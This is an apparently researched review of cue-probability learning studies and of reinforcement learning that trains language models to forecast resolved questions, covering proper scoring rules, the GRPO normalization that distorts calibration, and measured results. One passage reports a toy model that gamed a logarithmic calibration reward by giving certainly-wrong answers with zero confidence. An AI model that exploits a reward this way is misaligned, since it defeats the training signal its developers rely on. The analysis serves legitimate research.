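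The evidence on how noise affects learners is mixed. Within single experiments, people were less consistent when the task was noisier. In an experiment by Brehmer (1974) with 128 students, for example, people's policies fell short of the best ones because of inconsistency, and Holzworth reports that the inconsistency was greater when the task was less predictable. Across the tasks in their meta-analysis, however, Karelaia and Hogarth found practically no correlation between a task's predictability and either G or R_s. Predictability correlated with consistency in the field studies (0.52) but not in the laboratory. The tasks in the meta-analysis also differ in many other ways, so the single experiments are probably a better guide to the effect of noise on a learner.

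People learn positive linear relationships from outcomes far more easily than any other kind. In two experiments with a total of 80 students, Schmitt and Dudycha (1975, *Positive and negative cue redundancy in multiple cue probability learning*) found that participants did not learn tasks in which the cues had negative validities. A negative cue is as informative as a positive one, so the difficulty must lie in the learner. This fits Brehmer's finding that a negative linear relationship comes to mind less readily as a hypothesis. It also suggests that telling people a cue's direction should help most when the direction is unexpected.

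More trials help, but slowly. In one of Karelaia and Hogarth's regressions, each additional trial went with an extra gain of 0.0006 in achievement, or 0.06 for a hundred trials, but the effect was not robust. People can learn even unusual relationships with enough trials. In an experiment by Summers, Summers and Karkau (1969), participants predicted the age of simulated blood cells from two cues. According to Holzworth, they started out treating multiplicative and exponential relationships as linear, but learned to use them over 640 trials.

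Correlations between cues complicate these results. Karelaia and Hogarth compared tasks that gave people a chance to learn with tasks that did not. When the cues were highly correlated, G·R_s averaged 0.83 in the learning tasks and 0.46 in the others, though this comparison involves only 25 tasks. When the cues were uncorrelated, the averages were 0.73 and 0.72. Correlated cues can substitute for each other, so people may do well on such tasks without having learned which cue is responsible. By contrast, Lindell and Stewart (1974) found better performance when cues were less redundant, in an experiment with 80 students and 50 trials.

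People are therefore most likely to learn the right weights from outcomes alone when there are two or three cues, each with a positive and roughly linear relationship to the outcome, and at least a hundred or so trials. Information about cue validity is more useful when there are many cues, weak cues or unexpected relationships, provided it includes the direction of each cue and, where necessary, the shape of the relationship.

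### Achievement is not calibration

Nearly all of these experiments measured either achievement, which linear bias does not change, or the percentage of correct predictions, which depends only on which outcome the participant chose. Neither measures calibration, and most participants never stated a probability. The evidence that task information improves judgment is therefore mostly about how well people use the cues, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration.

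Balzer and colleagues are a partial exception. They also measured how close the students' predictions were to the actual numbers of wins, and task information improved this too. Newell and colleagues collected probabilities that a share price would rise, but their score measures discrimination rather than calibration. A participant would get a perfect score by answering 25% whenever the true chance was below 50% and 75% whenever it was above, even if the true chances were far from those answers.

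A few results bear on whether people's judgments are too extreme. Participants in Uhl's experiment tended to spread their estimates more widely than was best for accuracy, even after hundreds of trials with outcomes. Brehmer and Lindberg (1970) trained 54 students with a single cue whose validity was 0.45, 0.70 or 0.90. According to Holzworth's summary, the students were equally consistent regardless of the cue's validity, but their estimates were more extreme when the cue was weaker. The best response to a weaker cue is to stay closer to the average. Because there was only one cue, the students could not have misjudged the relative weights of cues. Their error was in how far they moved their estimates, which is the numerical counterpart of overconfidence in stated probabilities.

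## How resolved questions become a training reward

People in cue-learning experiments had to work out for themselves what each outcome implied for their next judgment. In reinforcement learning (RL), an algorithm does this for a language model by turning the outcome of a resolved question into a numerical reward and changing the model's parameters to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. The reward and a seemingly minor step in how the algorithm processes it both affect whether the model learns to say 70% for events that happen 70% of the time.

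### One training step

Developers first give the model a resolved question and only information from before the outcome was known. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they drew a random date between its opening and its scheduled close and gave the model only news headlines from before that date. The 14-billion-parameter model reasoned in writing and then stated a probability.

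The model forecasts the same question several times, and its forecasts differ because it chooses its words partly at random. Suppose it answers 70%, 80% and 90%, and the event happens. If the reward is the negative Brier score, −(p − o)², the rewards are −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01. The algorithm subtracts their average, −0.047, from each reward. It then makes the text of the 80% and 90% forecasts more likely, because their rewards were above average, and the text of the 70% forecast less likely.

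This update makes the model more likely to forecast 90%, even if the true probability was 70%. If the event had not happened, the forecasts of 70%, 80% and 90% would have earned −0.49, −0.64 and −0.81, and the update would have pushed the model towards 70% more strongly. Over many questions with similar evidence, the upward and downward pushes should balance when the model forecasts the true probability.

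*Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe published by Thinking Machines, uses 16 questions per step, with 32 forecasts per question, and goes through 1,024 questions twice in 128 steps. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the training loop to include the search for evidence. Its model searches a dated news archive, reads articles and runs calculations before each forecast, and it forecasts the same question on several dates. The eventual outcome determines the reward for all of those forecasts, so 1,028 events supply 3,965 dated tasks.

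Repeating questions during training can cause overfitting, because the model has already learned their outcomes. Turtel and colleagues found the overfitting severe, so they showed the model each question only once, in chronological order. The Thinking Machines recipe makes a second pass, but most of the improvement comes in the first.

### Why a reward for right answers leads to overconfidence

Most RL for mathematics and coding uses a simpler reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a forecaster can only answer yes or no, and the event has a 70% chance of happening. If the forecaster says yes in a share s of its attempts, its expected reward is

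0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s,

which is highest at s = 1. Training therefore pushes the model to say yes every time. The same happens if the forecaster states a probability and its reward is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is 1 minus the absolute error from earlier.

Proper scoring rules remove this incentive. Here are the expected rewards for several forecasts of the same event:

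| Stated probability | Probability given to the outcome | Negative Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.250 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.210 | −0.61 |
| 80% | 0.62 | −0.220 | −0.64 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.250 | −0.76 |
| 99% | 0.70 | −0.294 | −1.39 |

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected Brier and logarithmic rewards are both highest for a forecast of 70%. The logarithmic reward for a forecast of 100% is minus infinity if the event does not happen, so developers usually cap the penalty. Caps slightly weaken the incentive to report honest probabilities. Ye and colleagues treat any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when they compute the logarithmic reward, and they show that a forecaster that believes an event has a 0.05% chance then does better to report zero.

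A model can also answer a question and state its confidence in the answer. A right-or-wrong reward does not depend on the stated confidence, so nothing in training discourages the model from claiming 100%. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this reward on factual questions. The trained model stated a confidence of 90% or more for nearly all of its answers, although only 63% were right.

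### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues propose a reward that covers both, in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

A confident right answer earns 1, a confident wrong answer −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence 0.

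The expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. For a fixed answer with a chance p of being right, the model's stated probability q affects only the squared error, which is smallest on average at q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model cannot gain by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right but whose chance of being right is easier to state.

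The proof fails for the logarithmic score. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p + p·ln p + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. In that range, the model gets a higher reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence, which earns zero. In a toy task where the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution, the model trained with the logarithmic version did this, and its accuracy fell to zero. The model trained with the Brier version reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. On factual questions, the logarithmic version's accuracy did not collapse, so the risk depends on the task.

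For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues used HotpotQA questions, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of these paragraphs from the supplied text to vary how answerable the questions were. The last column shows average calibration on six other question sets, without further training.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other datasets |
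|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model with the right-or-wrong reward had an AUROC of 0.50, so its confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. RLCR's confidence did to some extent, so RLCR did more than lower every confidence by the same amount. Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty that RLCR's prompt requests. Adding that reasoning to the model with the right-or-wrong reward lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while RLCR without it reached 0.09. Calibration on unfamiliar questions remained poor in absolute terms.

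Researchers disagree about whether one reward should train both accuracy and calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the gradients for the two fundamentally conflict, and proposes training them separately. Damani and colleagues tried a form of separation in which the Brier reward affected only the analysis of uncertainty and the stated confidence. It preserved accuracy but gave an ECE of 0.08, worse than RLCR's 0.03. However, that version started from a model that was already overconfident, so the comparison does not show whether separation is better or worse. The theorem does not resolve the disagreement either, because it describes the best possible model rather than what happens during training.

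A yes/no forecaster cannot choose an easier answer, because the event is fixed, so a Brier reward alone is enough to reward both calibration and discrimination. But its task is harder in other respects. The outcome may depend partly on chance even given the forecaster's evidence, whereas the model in Damani and colleagues' experiment was uncertain about facts that someone could check.

### How GRPO can distort a proper reward

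Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO compares several answers to the same question, as in the training step above, and so doesn't need a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. In its standard form it also divides by the spread of the rewards. The adjusted reward, or advantage, of the i-th answer is

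A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The division puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, which can stabilize training. For a forecaster, it also changes which probability earns the most.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) identified the problem for yes/no outcomes. The three forecasts from earlier illustrate it, again assuming a true probability of 70%. The middle columns show each forecast's reward minus the group average, and the last two show the average advantage over many such questions, with and without the division.

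| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average without division | Average with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.043 | +0.157 | +0.017 | −0.56 |
| 80% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.16 |
| 90% | +0.037 | −0.163 | −0.023 | +0.40 |

Training correctly makes a forecast of 70% more likely and one of 90% less likely without the division, but does the opposite with it. The rewards vary about four times as much when the event does not happen, because high forecasts then receive large penalties of very different sizes. Dividing by the spread shrinks these penalties until they count no more than the small gains on the 70% of questions where the event happens.

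Ye and colleagues work out the probability that the distorted updates aim for. Let q be the true probability, and let σ₁ and σ₀ be the standard deviations of the rewards when the event happens and when it does not. For large groups, and leaving out ε, the effective target is

q̃ = (q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀).

If the forecasts cluster tightly around 0.8, the spreads follow from the slopes of the Brier reward at that point. The slope is 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 if the event happens and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, ignoring its sign, if it does not. The spreads therefore stand at 0.4 to 1.6, and the target is

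(0.7/0.4) / (0.7/0.4 + 0.3/1.6) = 1.75/1.94 ≈ 0.90.

The target also moves as the model's forecasts change. When the forecasts cluster tightly around m, the target odds equal the true odds multiplied by the odds at m. In this example, the true odds of 7 to 3, multiplied by the reported odds of 4 to 1, give 28 to 3, or about 90%. Once the forecasts reach 90%, the target rises to about 95%. Even correct forecasts of 70% get a target of about 84%. Whenever the true probability is above 50%, the target is higher than the current forecasts, so they drift towards 100%, and when it is below 50% they drift towards zero.

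Bereket and Leskovec analysed the logarithmic reward, found a similar pattern with the Brier reward, and conjectured that it holds for strictly proper scoring rules in general. For tight clusters and smooth rules, the conjecture follows from properness. The expected reward must be flat at the true probability, so the two slopes at any m must be in the ratio 1 − m to m. The rule for the odds is therefore the same for any smooth proper score.

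Subtracting the mean does not cause this problem, because it lowers the reward of every forecast in a group by the same amount and so preserves their order and the distances between them. Bereket and Leskovec show that the expected advantage is then exactly (G − 1)/G times the correct one for a group of G forecasts, because each forecast's reward is included in the average subtracted from it. This makes the update slightly smaller but leaves the target at 0.7.

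Proposition 2 in Ye and colleagues' paper extends the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. The training target becomes each outcome's probability divided by the spread of the rewards under that outcome, rescaled so that the results sum to 1. This target is correct only if all the spreads are equal. With several outcomes, the distortion can not only make the forecast overconfident but also flatten it or shift probability between outcomes. The result assumes that all forecasts in a group rest on the same evidence, which is not quite true of AlphaBet because forecasts in the same group may follow different searches.

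### The measured effect of the division

Three groups of researchers compared GRPO with and without the division:

| Experiment | Measure | With division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated events | ECE | 0.239 | 0.002 |
| Gene experiments | ECE | 0.292 | 0.036 |
| Polymarket questions | Forecasts in the 0–10% or 90–100% range | 39.3% | 7.9% |
| AlphaBet, Brier reward | Brier score (0 to 2) | 0.763 | 0.673 |
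| AlphaBet, logarithmic reward | Brier score (0 to 2) | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The first two rows come from Bereket and Leskovec. Their simulation had 20 categories of events, each with its own true probability, and a minimal model that chose a percentage from 1 to 99 for each category. With the division, the model learned to give 1% to every category below 50% and 99% to every category above. In the gene experiments, a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The share of forecasts on the right side of 50% hardly changed in either experiment, but discrimination got worse. In the simulation, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75, because a model that gives 99% to everything above 50% can no longer rank those events. Later recalibration cannot restore the lost ranking.

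The Polymarket figures come from Turtel and colleagues. A large share of extreme forecasts does not prove overconfidence, since some events are nearly certain. But their model with the division often gave probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including for a question about how often a politician would say a particular word.

Ye and colleagues provide the closest test on realistic questions, because they changed only the division and tried it with two rewards. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). With the Brier reward, the model with the division scored 0.09 worse, partly because it gave 121 invalid answers out of 3,188, against 3 without the division, and each invalid answer scored 2. Leaving these out shrinks the gap to about 0.04. With the logarithmic reward, both versions gave similarly few invalid answers, and the gap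 was still 0.09. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both versions, the division made the scores significantly worse under both rewards. It mostly harmed reliability rather than resolution, and accuracy did not differ significantly.

The evidence for leaving out the division by the spread is therefore strong, and Damani and colleagues also left it out of RLCR. Bereket and Leskovec found that other algorithms without this division, such as PPO and RLOO, produced calibration about as good as the corrected GRPO did.

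### Learning from one noisy outcome per question

Even an undistorted reward is noisy. If an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecast of 80% earns a higher reward than a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens, which is most of the time. The 70% forecast earns a higher Brier reward by only 0.01 on average, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 0.09. A learner would need about 340 such questions before the average difference was twice its standard error. In general, the number is 16q(1 − q)/d², where q is the true probability and d is the error in the forecast, so detecting an error half as large takes four times as many questions.

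Neither sampling more forecasts per question nor forecasting the same event on several dates removes this noise, because the forecasts still share one outcome. AlphaBet's training set has 3,965 tasks, which expose the model to evidence at many different stages, but it contains at most 1,028 independent outcomes.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried to measure how much noisy outcomes hurt training, using grade-school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One group of training runs rewarded a small model for getting close to the true answer. In the second, a biased coin flip replaced each answer, so that 60 became 100 with a 60% chance and 0 otherwise. The third rewarded only the format. After 512 examples, the model got about 75% of problems right when trained on the true answers, about 67.5% with the format reward and about 65%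 with the coin flips. In a separate attempt to train on the outcomes of real questions, the models ended up predicting 50% every time.

Levy kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation and, in an October 2026 note, calls this a weakness of the outcome-based results. The division distorts the target in the coin-flip runs but not in the runs with true answers, where each problem has only one possible result. The experiment therefore probably overstates the harm from noise alone. It is harder to explain the forecasts' move to 50% by this distortion, because on yes/no questions it usually pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%.

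Developers can reduce the noise by replacing the outcome with an estimate of the probability. Levy used Polymarket prices, which made learning much faster but pass on any systematic errors in the market. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast the winner of American football games in progress. Rewarding it with the actual result failed. When they replaced the result with the share of past games that teams had won from similar situations, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market. This works for football because many past games resemble the current one, but a one-off political question may have no comparable record.

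Noisy outcomes do not always prevent learning. Bereket and Leskovec's models became well calibrated from single outcomes once the division was removed. People in cue-learning experiments had to learn from about a hundred remembered outcomes, whereas a training algorithm makes a small change after each batch and can average over thousands of questions. Turtel and colleagues used 10,000 questions in their first experiments and later added 100,000 generated ones. But averaging removes only random error, so if the updates push a forecast toward 90% when the true probability is 70%, training on more questions brings the model closer to 90%.

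### One score for the whole answer

The reward is a single number, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every word the model wrote. In AlphaBet, those words include the search queries, the reasoning and the final probability. If a forecast scores badly, the update makes all of them less likely, even a good search or a correct inference. Only comparisons across many answers can separate the useful parts from the rest.

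In AlphaBet, the model can write notes in an optional notebook on one date and read them on the next. But each date's reward affects only the text from that date, so the reward for a later forecast does not reinforce the notes that improved it. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is one reason the notebook did not improve the forecasts.

A model's written reasoning can get worse while its forecasts improve. After Turtel and colleagues removed the division, their model made fewer extreme forecasts but sometimes mixed Chinese into its English or wrote gibberish. They added penalties for both, and for failing to explain the forecast. Singh and colleagues report that ordinary training corrupted their model's reasoning. They prevented this by letting the reward change only the final forecast.

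For the question of cue weights, the main limitation is that the score does not identify which cue the forecaster misread. Consider the simple forecaster of bills from earlier, which adds up weighted cues in log-odds. With a logarithmic reward, the gradient for the weight of cue j is

b · (o − p) · x_j,

where o is the outcome, p the forecast, x_j the value of the cue and b the overall scale. Suppose a bill has both the chair's support and heavy press coverage, each coded as 1. The forecaster says 80% and the bill fails. The update lowers both weights by the same amount, even if the forecaster had weighted the chair's support correctly and only overrated the press.

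Other bills can correct the mistake. If some have the chair's support but no press coverage, and others have press coverage but not the chair's support, the errors will on average occur more often with press coverage, and its weight will fall relative to that of the chair's support. A language model is harder to correct because it has no explicit list of weights for each kind of evidence. Training has to find better ways of reading the evidence among the answers the model produces. If all of them overrate press coverage equally, comparing them can't directly reward an analysis that doesn't. An overconfident model can still raise its reward by moving all its forecasts towards 50%.

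## What outcome training did to models' forecasts

Several teams have trained language models on the outcomes of resolved questions and published scores from before and after training. The trained models usually had lower Brier scores and lower ECE, sometimes by a wide margin. It is less clear what the models learned, because a lower Brier score can come from better calibration or better discrimination, but also from combining several forecasts per question, supplying better evidence, or getting the model to answer every time.

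### Scores before and after

In the journal version of their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 questions that a language model generated, mostly from news. The training algorithm, ReMax, subtracts a baseline from each reward but does not divide by the rewards' spread. They tested the model on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, combining seven forecasts for each.

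In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B without prediction markets, using the logarithmic reward on 5,120 questions. One language model wrote the questions from news articles published before a cutoff date, and another looked up the answers in later articles. The researchers then tested Qwen3-32B on 500 more of these questions and on 293 that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus.

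Researchers from the same company, joined by the forecasting scholars Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, later compared five proper rewards while keeping the data and all training settings fixed (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*). They trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 generated questions and tested it on 965. They drew five forecasts per question and scored each one separately.

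In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions with a Brier reward and tested it on 265. During training, they let the model gather its own evidence through up to three web searches per question, with filters to block later information.

| Study and test set | Test questions | Brier before | Brier after | ECE before | ECE after |
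|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket | 1,265 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| *Future-as-Label*, Metaculus | 293 | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| *Future-as-Label*, generated | 500 | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| Five-reward comparison, logarithmic | 965 | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.110 | 0.043 |
| Five-reward comparison, Brier | 965 | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.110 | 0.057 |
| Afifi and colleagues, Polymarket | 265 | – | 0.254 | 0.185 | 0.128 |

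The Brier scores in different rows are not comparable because some question sets are harder than others. Afifi and colleagues, for example, kept only questions with market probabilities between 10% and 90%.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated yes/no questions with a Brier reward. It reports results in Metaculus's baseline score, a rescaled logarithmic score that gives 0 for answering 50% every time and 100 for perfect foresight. Training raised this score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025. That is a gain of about 0.05 in the ordinary logarithmic score, close to the 0.045 that the same base model gained from the logarithmic reward in the five-reward comparison.

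Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained OpenForecaster on questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model gives one answer and its confidence in it. They trained it from Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news, plus 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. Their reward is the RLCR reward described earlier plus an extra point for a right answer. Without the extra point, about 40% of the time the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence.

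On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier-type score than gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, and it was more accurate than before training. But when Chandak and colleagues trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, the model got worse, probably because many of the questions contained their own answers. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the work, is mainly about filtering the training questions.

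### How much of the gain is calibration

None of the teams splits its Brier scores into Murphy's reliability and resolution, but the drop in squared ECE gives a rough estimate of how much of the Brier gain came from calibration. Reliability averages the squares of the gaps that ECE averages, so for the same bins it is at least as large as the squared ECE.

| Test | Drop in Brier score | Drop in squared ECE | Share |
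|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket | 0.025 | 0.004 | 16% |
| *Future-as-Label*, Metaculus | 0.068 | 0.036 | 54% |
| *Future-as-Label*, generated | 0.045 | 0.026 | 58% |
| Five-reward comparison, logarithmic | 0.021 | 0.010 | 49% |
| Five-reward comparison, Brier | 0.021 | 0.009 | 42% |

These shares are probably too low, because the squared ECE understates the reliability term when calibration gaps are uneven, and the gaps can vary more in a badly calibrated model. Even so, calibration seems to account for about half of the gain in the two 2026 studies. The share is much smaller for the 2025 model, which was already better calibrated before training and whose final score also benefited from combining seven forecasts.

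The five-reward comparison analyzes this more directly, using a statistical model that Satopää and colleagues published in 2021. The model attributes differences in Brier score to bias (probabilities that are systematically too high or too low), information (variation in the forecasts that tracks the outcomes) and noise (variation that does not). Training with the logarithmic reward lowered the estimated Brier score by about 10%, with 6.1 percentage points from less bias, 2.6 from less noise and 1.3 from more information. The Brier reward produced almost the same total, with 5.8 points from less bias, 0.4 from less noise and 3.7 from more information. Across all five rewards, less bias accounted for 58% to 78% of the improvement.

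Only 27% of the training questions resolved yes, and the trained models gave low probabilities far more often than the untrained model did. Much of what they learned could therefore be that most events in questions of this kind do not happen. Learning this does improve calibration, and it applied to the test questions too, since 28.5% of them resolved yes. But a forecaster could learn it without changing how it interprets the evidence.

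Discrimination improved as well, though less. The untrained model had an AUROC of 0.725. In Turtel and colleagues' main run, the model trained with the Brier reward reached 0.751 and the one trained with the logarithmic reward reached 0.741. That difference was probably luck, because when they trained three models with each reward, changing only the random seed, both groups averaged 0.740. Using a statistical model, they still estimated that across the repeated runs the Brier reward led to more information in the forecasts, and the logarithmic reward to less bias and noise.

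OpenForecaster's average score equals accuracy minus the mean squared error of the stated confidence, so a gain in score can be divided between the two. In a training run with 20,000 free-form questions, accuracy on a validation set of 207 questions rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and the score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. The mean squared error must therefore have fallen from 0.202 to 0.138. About a third of the gain in score came from more right answers and two thirds from better confidence estimates.

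Uniformly lower confidence cannot fully explain the lower error. A model with 22.4% accuracy that always stated 22.4% confidence would have an error of 0.174. The trained model's error was lower than that, so its confidence must have been higher, on average, for its right answers than for its wrong ones. The untrained model's error was higher than a constant confidence would have produced.

Chandak and colleagues also tried training the model, before RL, to imitate forecasts written by Grok-3-Mini. The resulting model was more accurate than OpenForecaster and almost perfectly calibrated, but its overall score was slightly lower. By the same formula, its confidences must have separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

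### More samples, better evidence, more answers

Combining several forecasts for the same question reduces random variation without any training. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues controlled for this by taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B. This improved the Brier score only from 0.247 to 0.239 on Metaculus and made it slightly worse on the generated questions, while ECE rose on both. Training lowered the Brier score of a single forecast to 0.179 on Metaculus and 0.198 on the generated questions, so reduced random variation explains very little of that gain.

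Sampling explains more of the gain in the five-reward comparison. Taking the median of five forecasts from the untrained model lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, about a third of the gain from training. It also raised AUROC to 0.742, as high as for a single forecast from the model trained with the logarithmic reward. In lens-model terms, this part of the improvement from training could come from greater consistency rather than better cue weights. But the median barely reduced ECE, from 0.110 to 0.107. Averaging does little to reduce an error that all the forecasts share, so more samples cannot explain the improvement in calibration.

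The effect of sampling is harder to isolate in the 2025 experiment because Turtel and colleagues report no seven-forecast score for their untrained model, and their best result added the 100,000 generated questions and the combined forecasts together. Most of the improvement came before these additions, since a single forecast from the ReMax model trained on the original 10,000 questions already had a Brier score of 0.199 and an ECE of 0.067.

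Mantic gave a model a research summary for each question and a tool for combining different scenarios into one probability. Training added 7 points to the model's score with both aids but only 3 without them, and the trained model without them never scored as high as the untrained model with them. The larger gain is consistent with RL helping more when the evidence is good, but Mantic removed the research and the tool together, so the difference could be due to either or both.

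Better searching does not seem to be necessary for better calibration. Afifi and colleagues trained and tested a version of their model that could not search and was not given a market price. Its ECE fell from 0.170 to 0.103, a larger relative improvement than the drop from 0.185 to 0.128 with search. They still argue that their model learned to forecast by learning to search, and when it could search, its attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question.

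The trained model in that experiment also submitted forecasts for nearly all the questions, up from 79% before training. During training, declining to answer received a reward of 0.55, the same as a forecast with a squared error of 0.45, so almost any moderate probability scored higher. Afifi and colleagues calculate ECE only over submitted forecasts, so the figures before and after training cover different sets of questions. This is barely a problem in the five-reward comparison, where every model gave a usable answer at least 99.7% of the time.

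### Learning when outcomes depend on chance

In Levy's coin-flip experiment, training on chance outcomes gave inconsistent results. Of the first two runs, one ended near the runs trained on true answers and the other near the runs that rewarded only the format. Across repeated runs, the results had a standard deviation of 2.5 points and averaged about four standard deviations below training on true answers. Levy concluded that models can probably learn from single outcomes, but would learn orders of magnitude faster from true probabilities.

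The studies that improved calibration used at least four times as many questions as Levy, who used 512, and most used at least ten times as many. Most also omitted the division by the spread, which Levy kept. Levy's experiment therefore shows that small runs with the standard algorithm can fail, but not that chance prevents learning.

Training on outcomes should improve calibration first, correcting general overconfidence or a general lean towards yes long before it corrects the weight given to a rarer cue. This is probably because a ten-point error takes about 340 questions to detect, by the earlier estimate. If all of a forecaster's probabilities are too high, every outcome in the training set is evidence of the error, and 5,000 questions are plenty. If the error affects only questions with one kind of evidence, say one in fifty, only 100 of the 5,000 outcomes are relevant.

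Levy trained small Qwen models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the prices of 512 high-volume Polymarket markets instead of outcomes. The models' forecasts ended up closer to the market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had not had this training. All three sizes stopped improving at about the same level, so Levy suspected that the short news summaries in the prompt were the limit. Prices are less noisy feedback than outcomes, but training on them evidently did not stop the models from relying on summaries that were wrong. When one summary wrongly stated that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already been broken in a way that settled the question, the model answered 100%, while the market price was 0.6%.

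### How far the calibration carries

If training teaches a model to be better calibrated in general, its calibration should also improve on questions unlike those in training. Chandak and colleagues tested this by giving a model trained on news events the short factual questions of SimpleQA and the difficult exam questions of GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Its calibration improved on all three. They point out that a user could therefore have the model say "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10%.

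The transfer is less impressive than it sounds, since a model that is overconfident everywhere could achieve it just by lowering all its confidences. The transfer also depended on the form of the question. Training only on free-form questions did not improve yes/no forecasts on Metaculus. Training on 20,000 yes/no questions raised the free-form score only from −0.009 to 0.004, compared with 0.086 for free-form training. Training on half of each gave the best compromise. So calibration carried over from news to science exams, which also required an answer and a confidence, but hardly at all between two forms of forecasting question. What the model learned seems tied more to the kind of answer it gives than to the subject.

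Another test is whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Chandak and colleagues asked OpenForecaster about events up to 2028 and applied ten logical checks, one of which is that the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 100%. They measured violations by the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting them, and by a second, statistical measure. In the main text they report improvements of 44% and 19%, but their detailed table shows only 15% and 4%. Results on the negation check got 46% worse on the first measure and 37% worse on the second. One possible cause is that the model learned to lean towards no. If a model lowers its probability for every yes/no question, it will also lower it for the negated version, and the two will add up to less than 100%.

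Leaning towards no helps on most forecasting questions. In the tournament before the one Mantic used, 18.8% of comparable questions resolved yes. A forecaster that gave that probability every time would have scored 22.3 points in Mantic's tournament, nearly half the trained model's 45.8. Researchers could test for this lean by training a model on questions that mostly resolve no and testing it on questions that mostly resolve yes. *Future-as-Label* comes closest to such a test with its Metaculus questions, which Turtel and colleagues did not write themselves. ECE halved on those questions, which is good evidence that the improvement is not specific to one question generator. After training, ECE was still 0.104 on the Metaculus questions, compared with 0.060 on the generated ones.

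### Small tests, market prices and old rivals

ECE is unreliable on small test sets because observed frequencies differ from true probabilities by chance. With ten equally filled bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected ECE of about 0.07 on 265 questions and 0.03 on 1,265. The trained model in *Do Your Own Research* is therefore closer to good calibration than its ECE of 0.128 suggests, but the size of its improvement is uncertain. Turtel and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.041 to 0.082 for their trained model's ECE, on nearly five times as many questions. Scaled to 265 questions, the margin would be roughly 0.045 in each direction, almost as large as the drop from 0.185 to 0.128. The improvement is more credible because Afifi and colleagues found a similar relative improvement in three separate setups. The drop in ECE in the 2025 experiment, from 0.089 to 0.062,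 is also not much larger than chance could produce.

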